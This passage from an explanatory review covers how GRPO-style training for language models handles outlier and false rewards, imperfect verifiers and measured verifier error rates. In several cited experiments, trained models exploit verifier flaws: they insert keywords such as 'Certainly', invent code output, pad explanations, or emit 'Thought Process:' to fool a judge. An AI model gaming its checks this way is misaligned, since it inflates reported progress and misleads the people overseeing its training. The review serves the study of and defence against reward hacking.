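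Suppose eight answers score 1 through 8. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so the answer that scored 7 has a weight of 1.09 and the one that scored 1 has a weight of −1.53. If the 8 becomes 500, the mean rises to 66 and the standard deviation to 164. The answer with the 500 then has a weight of 2.65, and the other seven have weights between −0.40 and −0.36. Training now discourages the answer that scored 7 almost as strongly as the one that scored 1. Raising the 500 to five million would hardly change these weights.

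GRPO therefore already limits the effect of a jackpot's size, and this can reverse the choice between the two slot machines. Suppose a model picks each machine in half of its 16 answers and the 500s are real. No jackpot appears in 92 per cent of groups, so the eight steady pulls have a weight of 1 each and the other eight have −1 each. In a group with one jackpot, the 500 has a weight of 3.87, but the second machine's seven pulls that paid nothing have about −0.26 each, so its combined weight is only about 2, compared with −8 in the groups without a jackpot. Across all groups, its combined weight averages about −7, so training moves towards the steady machine even though the second pays five times as much on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, the second machine's combined weight would average +16, so the division helps only if the 500s are false.

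### Why a robust centre is not enough

An obvious fix is to replace the mean with a robust estimate. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this but still divides by the batch's standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that a better estimate of the centre can't solve the problem alone. The other weights still shrink towards zero if the spread grows with the outlier, and the outlier's own weight can grow without limit if the spread doesn't depend on it.

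Their method, RoVR-GSPO, adds a bounded map. It replaces each reward's distance u from the centre with

$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

which is close to u for small distances and levels off at κ for large ones. The method then calculates both the weights and the spread from these mapped distances. The table applies each approach to the group of eight, with the median as the robust centre and κ = 4.

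| Group and method | Weight of the 1 | Weight of the 7 | Weight of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score 8, mean and standard deviation | −1.53 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Highest score 500, mean and standard deviation | −0.40 | −0.36 | 2.65 |
| Highest score 500, median and root-mean-square distance from it | −0.02 | 0.01 | 2.83 |
| Highest score 500, median and median absolute deviation | −1.75 | 1.25 | 248 |
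| Highest score 500, median and bounded map | −1.24 | 0.99 | 1.88 |

Only the method in the last row distinguishes between the ordinary answers without letting the 500 dominate. But if the 500 is real, this method gives it a weight of 1.88, only about a third more than the 1.43 it would give an 8.

The map also has very little effect when rewards are binary. It shrinks the success and the spread together, so a lone success among 16 still has a weight of about 4. The map therefore does not protect against a verifier that wrongly passes a single answer.

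### How group size limits the protection

RoVR-GSPO's actual centre is a version of median-of-means. It uses an M-estimate instead of an average in each block and adds a correction that recovers some of the precision lost by taking a median. To tolerate q completely corrupted blocks, it needs at least 2q + 1 blocks. To tolerate s false rewards in each remaining block, it needs at least 2s + 1 rewards per block. Together these require

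$$G\ge(2q+1)(2s+1)$$

Nine answers are enough to tolerate one bad block and one false reward in each of the other blocks, but eight are not. The guarantee also depends on where the false rewards fall. With nine answers in three blocks, four false rewards can break the estimate if two blocks contain two each, whereas a plain median of nine tolerates any four.

Larger groups make any robust centre safer against independent errors. If 10 per cent of rewards are false, at least half the rewards will be false in about one in 200 groups of eight, but in only about one in 16,000 groups of 16.

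### RoVR-GSPO's tests

Li and colleagues tested the weights on saved scores, without retraining a model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base, scored by the reward model InternLM2, and shifted one score per group by up to 16 standard deviations of the full set of scores. At the largest shift, the other 15 answers kept 3.6 per cent of their original contrast with standard weights, 3.5 per cent with the robust centre alone, and 52 per cent with the bounded map.

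The map still lost almost half of the contrast, probably because of the cutoff, κ. It was 1, about six times the typical standard deviation within a group, so the false score still inflated the spread. A smaller κ should preserve more contrast but would also compress more of the genuine differences.

A separate simulation shifted 16 of 128 normally distributed readings by eight standard deviations. When the false readings were spread over all eight blocks, the RoVR centre had a typical error of 0.27, compared with about 1 for the mean. When the false readings filled a single block, the RoVR centre's error fell to 0.12, while the error of an M-estimate without blocks stayed at 0.27. The groups in the training runs had only 8 or 16 answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well the block design works in training.

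The training runs used Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with rewards from either a rule-based verifier or InternLM2. The baseline was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts for changes in the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. RoVR-GSPO had the higher average accuracy over three runs in all 20 comparisons. Its mean gains over five benchmarks were 2.1 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for OLMo with the rule-based verifier, and 4.0 and 2.0 with InternLM2. RoVR-GSPO also did better in single runs on summarising reports and annotating tool calls.

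The robust reward statistics account for less than half of this gain. RoVR-GSPO also changes how GSPO combines token probabilities, and Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen with InternLM2 rewards. The reward change alone added 1.0 point on average, compared with 2.2 for the probability change alone and 4.0 for both. It did not change the score on the AMC23 benchmark, and on Minerva it scored 15.2 per cent, below plain GSPO's 15.8. Its largest gain, 3.3 points on AIME 2025, amounts to one problem out of 30.

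None of these runs added false rewards to the training data. They also measured only ordinary accuracy, so they can't show whether bounding the weights made the model lose rare solutions.

### Centring on the median

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) addresses a different problem. Academic labs with few processors may be able to generate only two or four answers per prompt, and the mean of so few rewards is unreliable. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 2. Their mean is 0.625, so training discourages the answer that scored 0.5, even if the model usually scores 0 on this prompt. Kim calls this a sign flip. To measure the damage, Kim reversed the signs of some weights in ordinary GRPO with groups of eight answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed weights rose, and reversing 5 per cent lowered it by about 4 points.

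MC-GRPO draws one extra answer so that the group has an odd number of answers, subtracts the median instead of the mean, and divides by the median absolute deviation. It then drops the median answer, whose weight is 0, so the number of answers in the update stays the same. If the extra answer in the example scores 0, the median is 0 and the answer that scored 0.5 gets a positive weight.

The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The middle column is a control in which Kim also drew an extra answer but kept the mean, then dropped the answer with the smallest weight.

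| Answers per update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra answer | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The control makes it unlikely that the gains come from extra sampling alone. MC-GRPO also beat GRPO in the other four combinations of model and dataset, which included Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. The same change helped two GRPO variants, DAPO and Dr.GRPO, in all but one case. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four answers, plain Dr.GRPO scored 76.0 per cent and the median version 75.9. Kim's Dr.GRPO runs do not divide by any measure of spread, so at least in those runs the gain must come from using the median as the centre.

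Some of the paper's reporting is inconsistent or incomplete. One table describes certain two-answer runs as drawing one extra answer, but the label in another suggests a larger group. The numbers for an experiment with combined rewards are marked as placeholders in its caption, so that experiment provides no evidence yet. The main results are single accuracy figures with no reported spread between runs.

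MC-GRPO uses the median but does not protect against false jackpots. It combines the median with the median absolute deviation, the same combination that gave the reward of 500 a weight of 248 in the group of eight. When rewards are binary and a group has an odd number of answers, more than half of them share the median reward, so the median absolute deviation is 0. Kim's formula then gives no weight to answers with the majority reward and divides the deviation of the others by a tiny constant. A lone success would determine the entire update, whether it was a discovery or a verifier's mistake.

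Kim did not add corrupted rewards or measure lost discoveries. The closest evidence is a test on harder competition problems after training with two answers per prompt. MC-GRPO scored 23.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 16.7 per cent, a difference of two problems.

### Removing the extra weight on rare successes

Wang and colleagues object to the weight of 3.87 because the lone success may be a lucky guess. The verifier is right about the answer in this case, but the reward is still corrupted in the sense that matters here, since it does not reflect the quality of the reasoning. If the model reasons its way to the answer with probability p_r, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability p_g, the share of correct answers that come from reasoning is

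$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g}$$

With p_r at 5 per cent and four options to guess from, this share is 17 per cent. If a guess is right only once in 200 attempts, the share is 91 per cent.

The problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues classify 56 per cent of the problems in a standard mathematics training set as having answers from a small set, and a program that always answers "2" gets 2.7 per cent right. But their classification includes integers from −100 to 100, where a random guess is right only about once in 200 attempts, so luck is a minor problem for many of these questions. With four options, pure guessing typically gives four correct answers out of 16, each with a weight of 1.73, and gives exactly one correct answer in only about 5 per cent of groups.

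Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure −n₊/n₋. The weights still sum to zero within each group.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO: success, failure | SignBalance: success, failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87, −0.26 | 1, −0.07 |
| 4 | 1.73, −0.58 | 1, −0.33 |
| 8 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 15 | 0.26, −3.87 | 1, −15 |

This removes the boost for a lone success but gives a lone failure a weight of −15. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of 16 correct answers, training pushes against that answer about four times as hard as under GRPO. SignBalance also shifts emphasis from hard prompts to easy ones. The successes in a group with 15 successes have 15 times the combined weight of the single success in a group with one. Under GRPO, these two weights are equal.

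Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with groups of 16 and compared SignBalance with seven other methods on eight mathematics benchmarks. SignBalance had the highest average, 36.6 per cent, compared with 36.3 for DAPO and 34.2 for GRPO. As expected from their argument, its largest gains over GRPO were on tests with few possible answers, such as SAT-Math (71.9 against 65.6 per cent) and AQuA (35.4 against 29.5). GRPO did better on two of the four open-answer tests, MATH-500 (56.6 against 53.6 per cent) and GSM8K (49.9 against 49.7).

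The loss on MATH-500 fits the idea that extra weight on rare successes helps when luck is unlikely. Two simpler schemes with fixed weights also lost 3 to 5 points there. SignBalance beat GRPO on the harder open-answer tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which is evidence against the idea. On OlympiadBench, however, the untrained model scored 10.3 per cent, higher than after training with any method (8.8 per cent for SignBalance and 7.1 for GRPO).

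The gains are also somewhat uncertain. For each method, Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks. GRPO's accuracy on three of the tests with few answers also varied between late checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Base and a somewhat different set of eight benchmarks, SignBalance beat GRPO on all eight, but by only 1.0 point on average. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8 per cent on six question-answering tests, against 36.4 for the best of six earlier agents.

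Wang and colleagues did not count how many correct answers came from guessing after training. They give two examples. In one, the GRPO-trained model correctly worked out that the answer was 18,107 and then chose the wrong letter. They also did not measure lost discoveries, though such a test is especially important for a method that reduces the weight of a rare success by almost three quarters.

### Choosing which rewards count

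Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, show that the same training method can either suppress extreme rewards or favor them. It sorts k rewards from lowest to highest and maximises a weighted sum chosen by the designer:

$$J=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j R_{(j)}\Bigr]$$

Equal weights α give the mean, weighting only the middle ranks gives a median or trimmed mean, and weighting only the top rank gives the best of k. OrderGrad calculates an answer's weight in the update by averaging this sum over subsets of the group that include the answer and subtracting the average over subsets that exclude it.

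With k = 4, the steady machine is worth 1 under every choice in the table, while the second machine's value changes completely.

| Ranks that count, out of four pulls | Value of the second machine |
|---|---|
| All four equally | 5 |
| The middle two | 0.15 |
| The top two | 10.0 |
| The highest only | 19.7 |

Favoring the top ranks increases the pull of real and false 500s alike.

Parmas and colleagues tested methods that suppress extreme values outside language models. In a regression where 12 per cent of the training labels came from a different line, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 1.1 on clean data. The median version had an error of 0.064 and the trimmed version 0.066, close to the 0.0625 that random noise makes unavoidable. In a simulated investment problem, they compared training on average returns with training on the worst fifth of outcomes. Training on the worst fifth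 reduced the share of trials that lost money from 35 to 0.5 per cent, but it also reduced the mean return from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent. All the returns in the simulation were genuine, so the drop of 3.9 percentage points directly measures the return lost to caution.

The language-model experiments favored the upper ranks. Parmas and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per prompt. They then drew 1,024 answers to each test problem to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only rarely. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

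| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base: pass@1 | pass@256 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO | 41.1% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| Highest of four | 35.9% | 78.5% | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Top two of four | 41.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 79.8% |

Pass@256 is the closest measure of lost discoveries in a language model among these studies. For Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO raised ordinary accuracy by 10 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.5, so the trained model no longer found some solutions that the untrained model could. GRPO's extra weight on lone successes did not prevent this, perhaps because a solution that appears once in 256 attempts shows up in only about 3 per cent of groups of eight. Training on the top two ranks avoided the loss and matched GRPO's ordinary accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO had the better pass@1, and the gain in pass@256 from training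 on the top two ranks was only about 2 points.

Pass@256 also counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses correctly once in 200 attempts, on average, has a 72 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, so part of the difference could reflect more varied guessing rather than more varied reasoning. Parmas and colleagues did not train a language model on corrupted rewards, the setting where favoring the top ranks would be most dangerous.

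## Experiments on how much verifier error training tolerates

None of the experiments on GRPO's weights deliberately gave a language model false rewards. Other researchers have done this, mostly with verifiers that mark each answer right or wrong, so the reward is 1 or 0. Robust statistics can do little to detect errors in such rewards, because a false 1 looks exactly like a true 1 and doesn't stand out from the readings around it as a false 500 would.

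*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a complete record of training does not help either. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatic marks. The proof applies the argument about the faulty sensor to a whole training run: a monitor that reads the prompts, answers, marks and gradients raises the alarm equally often whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that can work out the right answers, because that monitor has evidence the verifier did not supply.

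### J and the direction of learning

Two rates describe a right-or-wrong verifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index:

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

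Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each prompt as a small bandit problem whose arms are the model's recurring ways of answering. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. The verifier then accepts answers at an overall rate of q = TPR − Jp. The rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)), so in large groups GRPO gives a right answer an average weight of Jp/σ and a wrong one −J(1 − p)/σ, a difference of J/σ. With one arm for right answers, one for wrong answers and a learning rate η, p changes at the rate

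$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J = 0, training drifts with no set direction. If the model never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 because the verifier has nothing correct to reward.

According to this model, random errors change how fast training proceeds but not where it ends up, hence the title. This holds only without a KL penalty. With one, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the original model, and a lower J permanently leaves more wrong answers.

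To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run, eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
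|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: failing models may write longer answers, and their software gives answers over the length limit a reward of 0, which lowers J further.

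The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 did not do equally well, and σ offers a reason. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that wrongly rejects answers and 0.44 for the one that wrongly accepts them, so the formula predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections. The order reverses once the model gets more than half its answers right. (The paper links the result to its formulas for late training, but those favour the verifier with no false rejections.)

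Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model tolerated considerable verifier error. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and sometimes flipped every test result for a group of answers. The average score at two late checkpoints stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0 per cent at flip rates up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than those margins, and a loss of 2.9 points is still plausible at 20 per cent. Scores fell substantially at flip rates of 40 per cent and above.

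Flipping whole groups is a mild form of corruption. It reverses every weight in the group, so at a flip rate of e the average weights are 1 − 2e times the correct ones, and a group whose answers should all get the same mark still has no effect on training. Flipping answers one at a time can mark a single answer as correct in a group of wrong answers, and GRPO then gives that answer the extra weight of a rare success. At a 10 per cent flip rate, the best score was 89.1 per cent with whole-group flips and 86.4 per cent with single-answer flips, compared with 90.0 per cent for the clean run. The single-answer setting had only two runs.

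Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports an experiment that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40 per cent flipped, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although that error rate gives a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

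### How J differs from a breakdown point

If a verifier errs equally often on right and wrong answers, J reaches 0 when half of the verifier's marks are wrong. The median's breakdown point in long lists is also one half, but the two thresholds match only in this symmetric case.

Training can improve a model even when most of the verifier's marks are false, and can reverse when few are. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are right. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 70 per cent of the wrong ones marks 69 per cent of all answers falsely, but its J is 0.3, so the model should still learn. A verifier that accepts 1 per cent of right answers and 1.5 per cent of wrong ones marks only about 2.5 per cent of all answers falsely, but its J is −0.005, so learning goes backwards.

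A breakdown point covers errors placed anywhere, including where they do the most harm, whereas the J threshold assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Under this assumption, training can survive a majority of false marks because no kind of wrong answer gets an advantage over the others. The two measures also describe different failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, an estimate can't break down in the strict sense, but a learner can still move towards the wrong answers.

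### When most rewarded answers are wrong

Most rewards can go to wrong answers even when J is high. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers to hard problems and 1 per cent of them are right. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.85. It then rewards 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones.

| Answers | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 90 | 10 |
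| Wrong | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 rewarded answers (15 per cent) are right. Right answers would be in the majority only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.9 per cent.

Training can still improve the model because the model also learns from rejected answers. With the averages above, GRPO gives each accepted answer a weight of about 4.01 and each rejected one −0.25. Accepted wrong answers contribute about +1,986 in total and rejected wrong answers contribute −2,344, so the net weight on wrong answers is about −359. The net weight on right answers is about +359. If the model improves until 10 per cent of its answers are right, two thirds of the rewarded answers will be right. If it reaches 50 per cent, 95 per cent of the rewarded answers will be right.

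However, progress is slow at first. The false acceptances raise σ from 0.10 to 0.23, and by Rad and colleagues' formula the model learns only 36 per cent as fast as it would with a perfect verifier, compared with the 85 per cent one would expect from J alone.

The calculation also depends on how the 495 mistakes are distributed among the wrong answers. Suppose they all come from one trick, which appears in 5 per cent of wrong answers and always passes the verifier. The table and J stay the same, but right answers pass only 90 per cent of the time, so training favors the trick over solving the problem. As the trick spreads, the false-positive rate rises. J falls to 0 when 90 per cent of wrong answers use the trick, and to −0.1 when all of them do.

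### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. Systematic errors depend on the question or on something in the answer, such as a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. The trick above exploits a systematic error, and the contamination fraction is 1 for answers that use the trick, as it was for the action that always showed a false reward.

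They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and built particular faults into the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions, with an average of one attempt per question.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
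| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The keywords led to very different results because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly correct reasoning and soon got full reward for nearly everything, so training stalled. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Training rewarded this and penalized actually doing the arithmetic.

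Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average GRPO weight that answers containing the trigger would get under a perfect verifier. They ran 51 more experiments with three-word phrases as triggers. "To the result" appeared in 12.1 per cent of the untrained OLMo model's answers and "reason step by" in 12.8 per cent, so the verifiers started with similar error rates. The first phrase had a conditional advantage of 0.27, and its run ended at 68 per cent accuracy. The second had −0.13, and its run ended at 2 per cent, with the model repeating its instructions over and over. The trigger's frequency also matters. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers, and its run reached 89 per cent because the model dropped the phrase.

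An average error rate doesn't capture either factor. It also describes only the answers the model writes when the rate is measured. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the starting error rate. The results were worse than with the full range, probably because training pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 1. This only delayed learning, because the Qwen model started answering in Chinese.

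A verifier fault may also have no effect if the model never finds it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally from the verifier that caused the base models to collapse. When the word worked only half the time, the base models barely exploited it.

Moya and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted every right answer, so J could not fall below 0. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. They first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30 per cent right answers, 30 per cent accepted errors and 40 per cent rejected answers, giving a J of about 0.57. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were right. J had fallen almost to 0 because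 nearly every wrong answer now passed.

In their analysis, such a collapse reinforces itself. An accepted error adds to the training signal in proportion to its share of accepted answers, so training can push harder towards it as it becomes more common. Whether the share grows also depends on the extent to which learning the right answers makes the model more likely to produce accepted errors. In simpler simulations, accuracy rose throughout when errors initially made up 10 per cent of accepted answers. It rose and then fell when they made up 30 per cent, and fell from the start at 50 per cent.

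Outside evidence helped in both studies. Egashira and colleagues overcame most stalls by using a perfect verifier in one training step out of ten, but they had to use it in half the steps to prevent the "python" collapse. Moya and colleagues checked whether a quarter of the accepted answers were truly correct and used these audits to correct each update. Accuracy reached 95.2 per cent, close to the 97.2 per cent they got by auditing every accepted answer. Their audits were perfect because they knew the true answers in advance. Perfect audits are harder to arrange when nobody has a complete verifier.

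### Testing a verifier's rankings

A developer may be able to spot some dangerous verifiers before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts mattered and so score every explanation correctly, while training used a flawed verifier. The researchers measured each flawed verifier's selection error (the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher) and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

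One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it could not detect padding. It chose the worse explanation 21 per cent of the time. Models trained on it cited more and more facts, and their average score from this verifier reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on exact scores raised the true score to 0.87. A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50 per cent, but it did less damage because nearly all answers got full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect. The true score ended at 0.71.

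Selection error therefore has to be interpreted together with the direction of the scoring error and how quickly the scores reach their maximum. Across the original experiments, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that scored too low. Replications reproduced the general pattern but not the size of the damage.

### A test suite with natural errors

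Researchers chose the faults in all these experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead studied errors already present in MBPP's tests, which pass the same wrong programs every time.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using two sets of tests to assign rewards. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from an extended version called MBPP+. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with the same problems, settings and random seeds. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other problems with the larger kind of test suite. Before the runs began, Zhang registered the main comparison and the margin for judging it. The original tests would count as acceptable if they lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

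The shortfall was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75, so the original tests met the criterion. But they gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests, so a developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

The accuracy result is reassuring but limited, because training improved these models by only 2 to 3 points on MBPP problems and less than 2 on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The models were also small and the runs short. Zhang ran two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of false successes, though for one model the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

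To find out what kinds of programs had earned the extra reward, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite. About 48 per cent (confidence interval 36 to 61 per cent) contained real bugs. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The estimate started at 69 per cent and fell as Zhang identified more of these cases. In two other model families, the share with real bugs was 45 and 63 per cent. Unlike the accuracy comparison, this estimate was exploratory.

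The bugs did not spread, probably because there was no single trick for the models to learn. On the problem that was the largest persistent source of real bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and a program that passed by mistake usually got no more reward than a correct one. But in about 12 per cent of groups with at least one passing program, every pass was false, so only wrong programs got a positive weight.

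A check that took little compute identified most of the affected problems before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one such program, 45.9 per cent of the rewards during training went to false successes, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other problems.

### Measured error rates

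Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for verifiers in use. The last column of this table shows the base-rate calculation for three of them.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Share of rewards deserved if 1% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 23% |
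| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2.5% |

The reward model and the judge have a similar J, but a rare success is about nine times as likely to be real if the reward model accepts it as if the judge does. The rule-based checker's 100 per cent may be too high, because a test set can miss rare errors. One such checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

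Programs that compare a final answer with a reference usually err by rejecting right answers, often because of formatting. On mathematics, their precision was at least 99 per cent, but they accepted only 86 to 93 per cent of right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58 per cent. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of tasks.

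Language-model judges also tend to accept too much, and simple tricks can make this far worse. Single symbols or stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o, both old models. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### How the rates shift as a model improves

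Most of these figures come from fixed sets of answers, while a model in training keeps changing what it writes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges were worse at catching the errors of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall from 68 to 17 per cent in the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected, meaning its false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent.

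These comparisons used different models, so they show only indirectly what happens when one model improves. The training experiments had mixed results. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, but with Zhang's leaky tests the share of false successes stayed roughly flat. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run that used the model's own majority answer as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent in roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

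Real successes are also harder to recognize on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, judges rejected 49 per cent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. At the higher rate, a model that solved a very hard problem would get no reward about half the time.

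## Records of surprising results that proved real or false

In most of the training experiments, researchers knew which rewards were false because they had planted the errors. In ordinary use, someone has to check afterwards whether a reward was real. Companies that test product changes have the largest record of such checks.

### Product tests at Bing

An A/B test shows the current product to one random group of users and a modified version to another, then compares a measure such as clicks or revenue. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied 1,466 tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged 19 million users each. Their main measure was the success rate, the share of a user's searches that found what they wanted.

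Most changes had almost no effect, and the middle half of the measured effects fell within a range only 0.036 per cent wide. The largest gain was 1.525 per cent, about 24 standard deviations above the average. No test had a standard error above 0.1 per cent, so luck can't explain a gain of that size. Either the idea worked or the test had a fault. Practitioners valued a 1 per cent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

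To estimate the tail, Azevedo and colleagues treated each measured effect as a true effect plus normally distributed noise. In their best fit, the probability of a true effect larger than x falls like 1/x^1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a later overview, uses an exponent of 1.31 and cites signs of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too. The variance is infinite with either exponent, so error guarantees that depend on σ do not apply to these gains.

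The fitted distribution determines how much of a measured gain to believe. The table uses the 2019 figures for a typical Bing test, with a standard error of 0.0224 per cent. The last column shows the result of wrongly assuming that true effects are normally distributed with about the same variance as in the data.

| Measured gain | In standard errors | Expected true gain, fat tail | Expected true gain, normal |
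|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.15% | 6.7 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

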